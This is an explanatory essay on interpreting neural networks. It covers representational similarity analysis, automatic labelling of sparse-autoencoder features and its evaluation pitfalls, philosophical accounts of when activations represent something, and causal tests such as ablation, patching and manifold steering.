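RSA needs less adaptation for language models than activation maximisation does, because it doesn't synthesise inputs. But each layer produces a separate list of activations for each token, so researchers must first combine these into one list per sentence, for example by averaging.

Averaging activations over tokens can be misleading. De Varda and colleagues found that in most of their models, the first token, and sometimes a final punctuation mark, had activations orders of magnitude larger than those of the other tokens. They left these tokens out because including them inflated their results. In RSA, such a token could hide the differences between sentences. Suppose two sentences have average activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a large token adds 10 to the third unit in both averages. Their cosine distance falls from 1 to about 0.01, while their Euclidean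 distance stays the same.

Model matrices can come from people's ratings, such as those De Varda and colleagues used for how pleasant a word's meaning is, how arousing it is, and how much in control it makes people feel. The ratings are (6.9, 1.7, 7.4) for "calm", (2.6, 6.4, 2.7) for "panic" and (7.3, 5.6, 7.5) for "triumph". The Euclidean distance is 3.9 between "calm" and "triumph", 6.8 between "panic" and "triumph", and 7.9 between "calm" and "panic". A layer whose distances followed this order would match the emotional ratings, at least for these three words.

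One can also compare layers between two language models, as Cui and colleagues did with the copies they trained further on different languages.

### Automatic labels

An SAE can have many thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand. Researchers therefore give a language model passages that activate a feature and ask it to describe what the passages have in common.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to label features without relying only on the passages that activate them most. For each feature, a labelling model receives up to ten of the most activating passages and five from each quarter of the range of non-zero activations, and writes a one-sentence description. A second model then uses only this description to predict whether the feature is active in new passages. These include up to 50 in which it is active, 50 random ones in which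 it is inactive, and 50 harder cases in which it is inactive but a feature with a similar direction is active. The harder cases test whether a label is too broad, such as "legal language" for a feature that responds only to contracts.

Researchers use several tests of this kind. In detection, the second model takes a passage and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, it takes a passage with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens fit the label. In simulation, it predicts the feature's activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

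The way researchers build the test can produce a high score. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing results for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The results were measured by balanced accuracy, which averages the scorer's accuracy on active passages and its accuracy on inactive ones, so guessing gives 0.5. In runs from early 2025, the language models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.864 and 0.812, and the average over all the runs was 0.838.

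A rule that did not use the label scored 0.979. The pipeline had trimmed most active passages so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token, and the rule was to answer "yes" if that token was marked. The stored results did not include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the program had instead placed the marks in inactive passages at random, the rule would have scored 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. Another rule that only counted the marks, and so did not depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

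This does not prove that the language models exploited the shortcut. In the few cases where the middle token suggested the wrong answer, the models rarely gave that answer. But if a rule that ignores the labels scores higher than the models, their scores are not a valid measure of how good the labels are.

Chen then ran a simulation test on passages cut at random positions, which removed the advantage of guessing the middle token. With the correct labels for 49 features, a commercial model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the activations. When Chen shuffled the labels among the features, the correlation fell to 0.013. A smaller open model reached 0.194 with the correct labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The labels therefore contain information about the activations, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11 per cent of their variation.

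Even an accurate label may not describe something the network learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a comparison in which SAEs trained on language models with random weights scored similarly to those for trained models in several settings. They treat a label as a hypothesis. Top examples alone are weak evidence for it, correct predictions on new passages are better evidence, and tests with counterexamples and similar features provide the strongest support.

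Instead of labelling features, researchers can describe a whole list of activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a method that uses two adapted copies of a language model. One copy turns the list into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the list from that description. This avoids choosing axes, but a description can be good enough to reconstruct the activations without explaining what the model does with them.

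Detection, fuzzing and simulation all test whether a label predicts when a feature is active. In the made-up layer, the label "red" would get a perfect score for unit B, although B has no effect on the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish such labels from output-based ones, which predict what a feature contributes to the text the model generates. They cite a 2025 paper by Gur-Arieh and colleagues for this distinction.

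A unit's input-based and output-based labels can differ. Unit Q is most active for the red circle and is also active for the red square, so its input-based label might be "red things, especially circles". But its connection to the output has a negative weight, so any positive activation shifts the output towards "circle", even for the red square. The network answers "square" in that case only because P has a larger effect in the opposite direction. Checking an output-based label therefore means changing the unit's activation and seeing whether the output changes as the label predicts.

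## When is a representational description more than a convenient way of speaking?

More than one label can predict both when a unit is active and how it affects the output. "Square", "has corners" and "has straight sides" all correctly describe what unit A of the made-up layer responds to, because the three properties always occur together in the four inputs. The network gives the same outputs whichever description we choose, so the choice may reflect our interests rather than anything about the network.

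### The argument that content is a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan holds that this is the normal situation in the study of the brain. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, reconstructs her argument in order to answer it. Egan separates the "theory proper", which explains how a system performs a task, from a "gloss", which connects that explanation to things readers already understand. Her theory proper contains:

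- the mathematical function that the mechanism computes
- the algorithms, structures and processes that compute it
- the reliable covariation between internal states and things in the world under normal conditions.

Egan thinks that descriptions of what a state represents are glosses, which are indispensable for communication, but that the explanation itself would lose nothing without them. Suppose a brain state covaries with faces, with face-like shapes, and with two dots above a curved line. On her view, a scientist who says that it represents faces has picked the description that best conveys why the research matters.

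Egan holds that content belongs to the theory proper only if scientists distinguish internal states partly by their content, and a natural relation, independent of anyone's purposes, determines what that content is. She thinks neither condition holds, because scientists distinguish states by the functions they compute, and pragmatic considerations help to determine content. One of her examples is the edge detector in David Marr's theory of vision, which computes a function that picks out abrupt changes in brightness. It would compute the same function in a world where such changes marked shadows instead of the edges of objects, so the content could change while the computation stayed the same.

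### Two kinds of face cell

Heemskerk accepts both requirements and argues that a 2017 study of macaques by Chang and Tsao satisfies them. Chang and Tsao labelled landmarks by hand on 200 photographs of faces. They derived 25 numbers from these to describe a face's shape (the layout of its landmarks) and used another 25 for its appearance, such as the texture and hue of the skin. A list of 50 numbers therefore describes each face. Each cell also has a list of 50 numbers, called its axis, and its response follows the dot product of the two lists.

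If a face is described by one number for shape and one for appearance, it might be (2, 3). A cell with the axis (1, 0) then gives 1 × 2 + 0 × 3 = 2, and a cell with the axis (0, 1) gives 3. Both cells compute a dot product, so the type of function does not distinguish them. Chang and Tsao distinguished such cells by whether they respond to shape or appearance. Location would not have distinguished them, because both kinds of cell occurred in both areas they compared.

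Heemskerk answers the objection that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are mathematically different lists by arguing that no mathematical principle determines the numbers in an axis. Researchers obtain them from the cell's responses to measured differences between faces, and without that link we could learn little from the numbers about how the animal recognises anyone. This shows that the explanation needs a connection to the world, but Egan's theory proper already contains one, the covariation between states and their surroundings. Heemskerk therefore has to show that content is something narrower than covariation.

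The argument for this relies on limits to what a system can encode and decode. Faces covary with hands, for example, but hands play no part in recognising faces. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the cells that receive its signals treat any rate above 50 as 50. An experimenter could use this neuron's firing rate to tell the two colours apart, but the animal could not. Heemskerk therefore holds that the neuron does not represent the difference between green and blue, even if the experimenter finds it convenient to say that it does.

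Heemskerk also argues that a change in content restricted in this way changes the system itself, as Egan demands. In Heemskerk's thought experiment, all faces become flat, each gives off its own sound, and the shape cells come to respond to these sounds. The animal would then either no longer recognise faces or recognise them by a different procedure. But the thought experiment changes both what reaches the cells and what they are about, so Egan could attribute the whole difference to the changed covariation. The argument from coding limits is stronger, because it rules out some descriptions regardless of anyone's purposes.

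Chang and Tsao provide only part of the evidence this argument needs. They reconstructed faces accurately from the activity of about 200 cells and suggested that the brain reads the cells in the same simple way. Heemskerk acknowledges that this hypothesis still needs testing.

### A unit that prefers faces

Heemskerk uses the case to draw three principles for finding research in which content helps to explain something. The study should offer a hypothesis about what the system itself can decode. It should describe the content in technical terms precise enough to test. The representation should serve a capacity that involves the outside world, such as recognising faces.

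Suppose activation maximisation produces an image of a face for one unit of an image classifier. On Egan's view, we could explain the unit completely by giving its weights, its effects on later layers and its covariation with properties of the images. The word "face" would only help readers follow the explanation.

Heemskerk's principles lead to nearly the same verdict. The classifier's task concerns things in photographs, so the unit arguably satisfies the third principle. But a feature visualisation doesn't include a hypothesis about what later layers decode from the unit, and "face" is an everyday word that nobody has defined for the purpose. Heemskerk applies the same standard to the macaque cells, concluding that they represent shape in Chang and Tsao's technical sense and that saying they represent faces is merely a gloss.

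The two views diverge only after further research. Researchers could synthesise faces that differ in measured ways, such as the distance between the eyes, find out which differences the unit responds to, and propose how the next layer uses them. Heemskerk would count the resulting description as part of the explanation. Egan could still call it a gloss on the computation and the covariation. Both would then predict the same behaviour from the network and disagree only about which part of the theory explains it.

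### Can content cause anything?

Even when a unit's content is described precisely, that content may seem to have no causal effect. The next layer multiplies the unit's activation by a weight, and it would do the same if the unit had reached that activation by accident and had no connection with faces. *Neural Representations Unobserved*, a paper on the philosophy of neuroscience, presents this as a difficulty for anyone who wants to explain behaviour by both mechanisms and content, because the vehicle (the physical state that carries the content) seems to cause the behaviour by itself.

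The distances between dots on a road map are physical facts about the paper. They influence where a driver goes, and they also determine which distances between towns the map represents. Some philosophers therefore hold that the brain contains structural representations. In these, parts of the vehicle (the physical thing that does the representing) correspond one to one with parts of the thing represented, and a relation among the vehicle's parts mirrors a relation among the parts of that thing. On Paweł Gładziejewski's widely used account, this similarity must also guide the system's actions, meaning that a closer similarity gives the system a better chance of success. It must do so even when the thing represented is absent, and the system must be able to detect errors.

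*Neural Representations Unobserved* argues that nobody has yet found such structures in the activity of the brain. One of its examples is the sensory "homunculus", a strip of cortex where neighbouring patches mostly respond to neighbouring parts of the body. If one could move the neurons around while preserving all their connections, the strip would no longer resemble a body, but behaviour should stay the same. In a 2016 experiment by Hartmann and colleagues, rats received signals from infrared sensors through this strip. They learned to discriminate infrared lights whether the wiring followed the layout of the body or scrambled it, although scrambling slowed their learning. *Neural Representations Unobserved* reaches the same conclusion about activation spaces.

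The four-unit layer for compass directions shows how this can happen with distances. Its squared distances match the angles between the test directions at φ = 45° but not at φ = 0°, although each works equally well with a suitable readout. If we keep the readout that suits φ = 0° but change the units to φ = 45°, the match improves, yet every answer is wrong by 45 degrees. The structure of the layer affects the output, but a closer match between distances and angles does not make success more likely, so on Gładziejewski's account that match is not what makes the layer a representation of direction.

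### Relations that a system exploits

In a 2018 book, Nicholas Shea developed an influential account on which an internal state represents something in the world when the system exploits a relation between the two to perform its task. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes the two relations Shea discusses in depth. One is correlation, like that between smoke and fire, and the other is structural correspondence, like that between a map and a city. What the state represents then helps to explain why the system succeeds at its task and why it sometimes fails.

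Activation maximisation gives evidence of correlation. If a synthesised face strongly activates a unit, something in that image affects the unit. RSA gives evidence of structural correspondence, because a high score means relations among activations resemble relations among inputs. Neither method shows that the network uses the correlation or correspondence. In the made-up layer, for example, unit B and the distances between activations both follow colour, which the network never uses.

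A network may exploit something that contributes to a high RSA score without exploiting the correspondence that the score measures. The made-up network exploits the correlation between unit A and shape, but it never compares one input with another.

Other systems do use distances. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, describes programs that learn video games by storing each screen together with the rewards that followed. To choose an action on a new screen, they average the rewards stored for similar screens and give more weight to the more similar ones. Suppose the weight is 1 divided by the distance in activation space. If a screen at distance 1 led to a reward of 10 and a screen at distance 3 led to a reward of 2, the estimate is

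(10 × 1 + 2 × 1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 8.

Swapping the two distances lowers the estimate to 4. Such a program chooses better if screens with similar expected rewards lie close together, so it uses the structural correspondence that RSA measures.

### Patterns, single units and brain scans

Shea also claims that the vehicles in a deep network are patterns of activation across a whole layer, not the activations of single nodes. The argument is about levels of explanation. Training enables the network to map regions of input space to the right outputs, which the network does by transforming one distributed pattern into another. At the level below, a single node only adds up weighted numbers and applies a fixed function, whatever the task. The physical processes in the computer chip are one level further down.

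If Shea is right, activation maximisation applied to one unit examines only one coordinate of the vehicle, while RSA examines patterns, which are the appropriate level. The made-up network is an awkward case for this view. Its patterns for the red square, (1, 3), and the blue square, (1, 0), lead to the same output because the output depends only on the first number, the activation of unit A. Describing unit A alone therefore captures what the network uses more exactly than describing the whole pattern. Shea's view is more plausible for layers in which many units contribute to each output.

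In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) treat it as an open question when vehicles align with single units and when they align with other directions in activation space. They doubt that a network must have one true decomposition, and would judge each decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They also note that researchers use "feature" for both vehicle and content. "The network has a face feature" may mean that someone has found a particular direction in activation space (the vehicle), or that the network responds to a particular property of pictures (the content).

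RSA on brain scans does not directly measure the vehicle of a representation, the pattern of neural firing. A voxel can contain millions of neurons, and the scanner measures the oxygen in the blood around them, which is not the signal that one brain region sends to another. Distances between voxel patterns are therefore only a proxy for distances between firing patterns. The agreement between human scans and macaque recordings suggests that they are still informative, but they cannot show which neurons carry the information or whether later stages of processing use it.

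The case for a representational description is stronger when the representation is linked to behaviour. In 2014 Charest and co-authors found that people who differed in how similar their brain activity patterns were for familiar objects also differed in how similar they judged those objects to be. This makes it more likely that the judgements depend on the patterns, although a common cause could shape both.

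Defenders of RSA can also note that psychologists have long accepted less direct evidence. In 1971 Shepard and Metzler found that the time people took to decide whether two drawings showed the same solid object increased linearly with the angle between the objects. Psychologists inferred that people rotate a mental image, even though reaction times don't reveal the image's neural vehicle. RSA at least indicates where in the brain to look for it. In an artificial network, researchers can read every activation, so the remaining question is whether the network uses the structure RSA finds.

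### Usable information and used information

A layer can contain information in a form that later layers could easily use, even if they don't. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) builds a three-level framework around this distinction. At Level 1, any internal state that carries information about something represents it. Level 2 covers states that a system could use, because the information is relevant to its goals or has a suitable format. Level 3 covers states that affect what the system does. The paper does not treat the higher levels as more correct, because each level suits different research.

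Format matters because a state can carry information that is hard to extract. Signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them much further before a simple decoder could read out the object's identity. "Simple" here usually means linear: the decoder computes a weighted sum of its inputs and compares it with a threshold.

A layer's activations can completely determine a property that no linear decoder can read from them. For example, an invented layer has two units, each either on (1) or off (0), and an input has the property when exactly one unit is on. The property is then present for the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) and absent for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights, a linear decoder's weighted sums for the first two activations have the same total as those for the last two, so the first two cannot both be above a threshold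 while the last two are below it. RSA gives a correlation of −1 with the property, because the squared distance between two inputs' activations is 2 when both inputs have the property or both lack it, and 1 when only one has it.

Baker and colleagues place RSA at Level 2, partly because the Euclidean distances between all the inputs are enough to predict how well a linear decoder could separate any two groups of them. But this applies to the whole dissimilarity matrix, and a single correlation with a model matrix provides less information. A low score also does not show that a property is unusable, as the hard property in Lampinen and colleagues' networks illustrates.

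A preferred input fits Level 1 best. It does not by itself show that a unit separates faces from everything else. If the unit did separate them, the next layer could easily read the difference from that unit's activation alone.

Level 3 requires causal evidence, typically from interventions, and even this may not settle what is represented. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the frog brain that respond to small, dark, moving spots and help the frog catch prey. Researchers have known this for decades but still debate what the cells represent.

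Varying the stimulus can narrow the possibilities. Some studies suggest that frogs respond to cardboard cutouts with only the general shape and movement of worms in the same way as they do to worms. If so, catching prey depends only on features that the cutouts and worms share. If a classifier still answered "face" when shown two dots above a curved line, we could conclude that it needs nothing more face-like to give that answer. Experiments like these can rule out many of the descriptions that, on Egan's view, scientists choose between for convenience. Scientists can then choose freely only between properties that no experiment has distinguished.

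### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

In a 2023 paper on language models, the philosopher Harding proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. As Yetman reports them, the pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property for some input.

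The first criterion has an exact measure, mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the entropy of X, which measures how uncertain its value is, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. In the made-up layer, if all four inputs are equally common, the uncertainty about shape is 1 bit. Knowing unit A's activation removes all of it, so A carries 1 bit of information about shape. Unit B carries 1 bit about colour and none about shape. Only A also satisfies the criterion of use.

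The third criterion is harder to apply because whether a response is a mistake depends on what the response represents, as with the cells that fire at looming shapes. Baker and colleagues use the example of electrical outlets, in which people often see faces. Suppose the brain's face area responded to outlets exactly as it does to faces. At Level 1, it would represent "a face or an outlet", so neither response would be an error. At Level 2, we may assume that the area's task is to identify other people, which would make its response to an outlet an error. At Level 3, the response to an outlet would be an error if it made someone act as if a face were present.

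RSA can reveal possible errors, but it cannot provide the standard for judging them. If a brain region usually arranged animals by how dangerous they are, and one person's response to a mouse fell among those to lions and tigers, the distances would show only that the mouse was in an unusual place. Saying that this person misrepresented the mouse assumes that the usual arrangement is correct.

Yetman replaces Harding's list with four conditions, which he considers sufficient but perhaps not necessary. An internal state represents a feature of the world or of the input if:

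- it carries information about the feature
- the system can exploit that information
- doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature
- the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Behaviour is "robust" if it survives small changes in conditions, which it often would not do if the system merely looked up stored answers. One of Yetman's examples, Othello-GPT, is a language model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. It made legal moves up to 99.99 per cent of the time. After retraining on data that lacked a quarter of the game's possible continuations, it still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time in ordinary games. Memorised sequences could not easily explain this, although Yetman does not treat success on new inputs as proof of representation by itself.

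He leaves out misrepresentation because he rejects the idea, which he attributes to both Harding and Shea, that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. For example, someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Someone whose map is right about the highways and wrong about everything else will do well if they stay on the highways.

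These cases show that success depends on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. They are weaker as an objection to Harding's criterion, which requires only that error be possible. The second map is mostly wrong, and we can say so only because it is a map of Toronto. Without the criterion, we would need another way to decide whether a network represents "face" or "face or outlet". Yetman's conditions refer to behaviour related to the feature, but a network's response to an outlet could count as related to either one.

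### Networks without an evolutionary history

Many philosophers think a state's history determines when it misrepresents the world. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a talk for a 2026 conference, describes broad agreement on the main components of a theory of representation. On this view, internal representations stand in causal and informational relations to the world, and their function is to carry information about it because natural selection favoured them for doing so.

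Trained networks may satisfy neither condition. Most have no bodies and learn from texts and photographs, which are already representations made by people. They did not evolve by natural selection, and it is unclear whether training is the kind of learning that can give internal states a function.

The talk considers three responses. The least promising is to apply existing theories unchanged. The second is to modify them. A modified theory would have to show that contact with the world through human-made data is enough for a network to represent it, and that training selects internal states because of how the world is and not merely because of how people represent it. Otherwise a network would represent only human representations. The third is to develop a new theory for networks. This might turn out to be the same as the modified theory, or it might differ so much that it casts doubt on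 applying the methods of cognitive science to networks at all.

The first doubt seems less serious for photographs than for text, because light from an actual face produces a photograph of it, whereas a sentence about a face depends on what its writer noticed and chose to say. The doubt about selection remains, because classifier training usually rewards agreement with human labels. If people had labelled every photograph of a shop-window mannequin "person", training would favour units that respond to mannequins and people alike. A strong response to a mannequin would then be correct by the standard of training, even though no person is there.

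Shea takes the standard of success from the task that engineers designed or trained the network to perform, so it doesn't require natural selection. But the mannequins show that this standard may concern the labels instead of the things in the pictures. Heemskerk's coding limits and Yetman's four conditions don't involve history, so they apply to networks as easily as to brains, but they also specify less about what would count as an error. Yetman leaves open whether language models represent the wider world or merely features of text. Similarly, evidence that later layers use the activation of the unit that responds most to faces could establish that the unit represents something, without showing whether it represents faces or pictures that people would label as faces.

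## How can one test whether the described structure does causal work?

Researchers can test whether a network uses a unit's activation even if they have not settled exactly what the unit represents. They change the activation, run the later layers on the altered value, and compare the new output with the old one. This kind of evidence is needed to meet both Harding's criterion of use and Shea's requirement that a system exploit a relation.

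Three interventions are common. Ablation sets a unit or direction to zero or to its average value. Patching copies an internal state from one run of the network into another. Steering moves a layer's activations along a direction, usually by adding the same list of numbers to them for every input.

### Ablating the made-up layer

In the made-up layer, unit B dominates the distances between inputs, but the network still gets all four answers right when B is set to zero. Setting unit A to zero makes the network answer "circle" every time, so it gets two of the four right, no better than guessing.

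Ablation is harder to interpret in the rotated layer, where unit P responds most strongly to the red square and unit Q to the red circle. The network computes the readout (P − Q)/√2 and outputs "square" if this value is above 0.5.

| Input | P | Q | Readout | Readout with Q at zero | Readout with P at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 2.83 | 1.41 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Blue square | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
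| Red circle | 2.12 | 2.12 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With Q set to zero, the network classifies both red inputs as squares and both blue inputs as circles, so its output now depends only on colour. It therefore misclassifies the red circle and the blue square. The first error is expected if Q is a red-circle detector, but the second is not, because Q's activation is lowest for the blue square. A researcher who tested only red circles would have mistaken the result for confirmation that Q detects them.

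One can also ablate a direction. Removing (P − Q)/√2, the old unit A, makes the network answer "circle" every time, and removing (P + Q)/√2, the old unit B, changes no answers. These results match those from the original layer, so ablation still works after the rotation if one chooses the right directions.

In a trained network, nobody knows the right directions in advance. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, explain one way to look for them, iterative nullspace projection. Researchers train a linear classifier to read a property from the activations, remove the direction it relies on, and repeat the process on what remains until no linear classifier can find the property. If the network then performs worse, it was probably using the property. In the made-up layer, one could remove shape or colour this way, but only removing shape would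 change the answers.

### Patching and steering

Millière and Buckner illustrate patching with a language model that completes the sentence "The capital of France is". Researchers store the activations from this run, then give the model the same sentence about Germany, for which it outputs "Berlin". They then run the Germany sentence again, but replace one component's activation with the stored one from the France run. If the model now outputs "Paris", the component carries information that the model uses to produce its answer.

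Patching is a more specific test than ablation. Removing a component may spoil an answer merely because later layers need some signal from it, whereas with patching we predict one particular new answer. In the made-up layer, copying A's activation from the blue square run into the red circle run changes the answer to "square", as we would expect if A carries shape. Copying B's activation between any two runs doesn't change the answer.

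A good prediction can also be about the kind of mistake a network will make. In the sentence "the keys that the man holds are old", "that the man holds" is a relative clause, and "are" has to agree with "keys", not "man". In a 2021 study that Millière and Buckner describe, Ravfogel and colleagues altered BERT's activations for a missing verb so that they wrongly represented it as inside or outside such a clause. If the model uses clause boundaries as grammar suggests, it should make more agreement errors when the verb is represented as inside the clause and fewer when it is represented as outside. Random damage would be unlikely to produce both effects.

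Researchers often steer a network by adding the difference between two average activations. The squares in the made-up layer have average activations of (1, 1.5) and the circles (0, 1.5), so the difference is (1, 0). Adding it to the blue circle's activations changes the answer to "square". If the researcher had collected only red squares and blue circles, the difference would have been (1, 3), and adding it would have worked just as well, although the 3 has no effect on the output. Successful steering therefore shows that at least part of what was added affects the output, but not that all of it does.

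### Do selective units matter more?

If the units with recognisable preferred inputs were the ones a network relies on, removing highly selective units should do more damage than removing others. Morcos and co-authors tested this on image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They measured each unit's selectivity with an index like the one in the lighthouse example, which compares the unit's average activation for the class that activated it most with its average for all the others. They then ablated units and measured the loss in accuracy.

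Selectivity was a poor predictor of a unit's importance. In early layers, more selective units tended to matter less, and in later layers there was no relationship. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that removing any one unit usually had little effect on accuracy, and that networks that generalised well withstood ablation much better than networks that had memorised their training data.

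Removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing overall accuracy. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes recognises 80 per cent of lighthouses, and removing one unit lowers this to 20 per cent without affecting any other class. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.06 percentage points, so the unit looks unimportant if overall accuracy is the only measure.

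*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) therefore measured accuracy class by class. Removing a single unit tended to reduce accuracy significantly for a few classes, and the unit's selectivity predicted the reduction reasonably well. In 2020, Bau and colleagues removed the units most important for recognising a particular kind of scene and found that accuracy fell mainly for that kind. These findings are compatible with those of Morcos and co-authors. Accuracy for lighthouses is the relevant measure for testing the claim that a unit detects lighthouses.

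The result may also depend on the type of selectivity. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units highly selective for edge orientation reduced accuracy more than removing less selective units.

Visualisations had suggested that a family of units in Inception-V1 responded to curves at different angles. In their curve-detector studies, Cammarata and colleagues (2020 and 2021) not only removed units but also checked whether the weights leading into them would produce such a response, and then built replacements by hand. Replacing a unit tests a description more severely than ablating it, because the description has to be detailed enough to build a working part from. In the made-up network, a hand-built unit that gives 1 for squares and 0 for circles could replace A without changing any answers, but a hand-built unit for "red square" would make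 the network misclassify the blue square.

### Moving along a circle of days

The overall shape of a layer's responses could be incidental, since linear networks can give the same outputs even when the distances between their internal responses are very different. Ablating single units or directions doesn't test whether the shape matters, so researchers move activations through the space and check whether the output changes as the shape predicts.

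Researchers had already found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, and in both cases had written new points on these shapes directly into the model's activations. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general account in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and people's ages.

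For each possible answer, they averaged the activations in layer 28 over all the questions with that answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through the averages, a loop for days and months and an open curve for letters and ages. They fitted a second curve to the probabilities the model gave to each answer. This curve had the same kind of shape, because a model that answers "Friday" gives most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday.

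To steer from Tuesday to Friday, they replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points in turn, taken either along the curve or along the straight line between the two days' average activations. On an ideal circle of radius 1 with seven equally spaced days, the midpoint of that line is only 0.22 from the centre, far from any activation that a day normally produces. The curve stays at a distance of 1 from the centre and passes through Wednesday and Thursday.

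The model's answer moved smoothly from one day to the next along the curve, but along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes had more probability than any single answer. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how unnatural the outputs were by the distance −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) between the probabilities p after steering and the nearest probabilities q on the output curve, which is zero if p and q are identical. The last two columns of the table give the total of this distance along the path, and the two before them show how well distances between activations correlated with distances along the output curve.

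| Task | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight-line distance | Unnaturalness, steering along the curve | Unnaturalness, steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The outputs therefore moved as predicted. The correlations also matter for RSA because its Euclidean distances are measured in a straight line. For ages, straight-line distances would have suggested only a weak match with the model's outputs, although distances along the curve matched them almost perfectly.

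Some of this success follows from how Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the curve. They used the known order of the days, so the curve had to pass through the average activations for Wednesday and Thursday on the way from Tuesday to Friday. Replacing an activation with the average for Wednesday is a form of patching, and the model then unsurprisingly answers "Wednesday". *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) proposes learning the curved set of activations from the data instead.

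A second experiment provides stronger evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would produce a path along the output curve, without requiring them to stay near the activation curve. The resulting paths still followed the activation curve fairly closely for days, months and letters, with R² between 0.75 and 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. For ages, R² was only 0.47, compared with 0.24 for straight lines. The search was confined to 32 directions from the space in which the activation curve had been fitted, so it could not have found very different solutions elsewhere.

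The method also worked for a 5 by 5 grid that the model had to learn from its prompt. The prompt listed words in the order a random walk visited them on the grid. Steering along one coordinate of the fitted surface moved the model's predictions up or down within the same column of the grid.

In a further test, on a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, the distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99. That figure is weak evidence, because the researchers calculated the network's "output" for the car's position from how close its activations were to the average activations for each position. The pictures the network generated are more convincing, because the car moved smoothly uphill along the curve but became blurred and then jumped along the straight line.

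### Changing one belief without changing another

Steering along a curve can also separate two properties that steering along a straight line changes together. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a curve.

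The researchers then tried to shift the mean of the model's predictions from 300 to 500. Steering in a straight line towards the average activation for 700 could bring the mean to 500, but it made the predictions much more spread out. Steering along the curve changed the mean and kept the spread close to 100. A halfway point can have the right mean but the wrong spread. For example, an equal mixture of two normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and standard deviations of 100 has a mean of 500 but a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224.

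Linear classifiers could predict the mean from the activations with 87 per cent accuracy in the first layer and 99 per cent in the last. Yet steering along the difference between the classifiers' directions for 300 and 700 also distorted the spread. So a direction that is good for predicting a property is not always good for changing it. Combining many such classifiers, each for a different mean, worked better, but only between about 300 and 500.

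In both studies, the researchers knew the right order of the answers or numbers in advance, and the property appeared directly in the model's next word. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they have not manipulated intermediate quantities, such as an object's shape when a network needs it to estimate the object's weight. A structure found close to the output may only reflect an answer the network has already chosen. They also leave open whether abstract tendencies such as flattery have a geometry that could be used for steering in this way.

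### When other units take over

Ablating a unit can leave a network's answers unchanged even though the network uses that unit. Suppose the made-up layer had a second shape unit, A′, with the same activations as A, and the network answered "square" if A + A′ was above 0.5. Ablating either unit would leave all the answers right, because the other would still make the total 1 for squares. Only ablating both would show that the network depends on them.

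In the dispute about selective units, *Selectivity considered harmful* reports that a follow-up study confirmed Morcos and co-authors' results for single units, but found selectivity beneficial when it removed many units cumulatively. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes the benefit as mild. Even cumulative ablation shows only what a trained network relies on, not whether the network had to develop selective units.

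Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need class selectivity by adding a penalty on it to the training objective. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* reports that networks do not need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. An ordinary network may still use its selective units, even though a network can be trained to work without them.

### Activations the network never produces

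An intervention can also mislead by creating a state that never occurs when the network runs normally. Patching one unit in the original made-up layer avoids this problem, because each of A's two values already occurs with each of B's. In the rotated layer, however, copying Q's activation from the blue circle into the run for the red circle makes P 2.12 and Q 0, a pair that no input produces. The readout is then 1.5, and the network outputs "square" although both inputs were circles.

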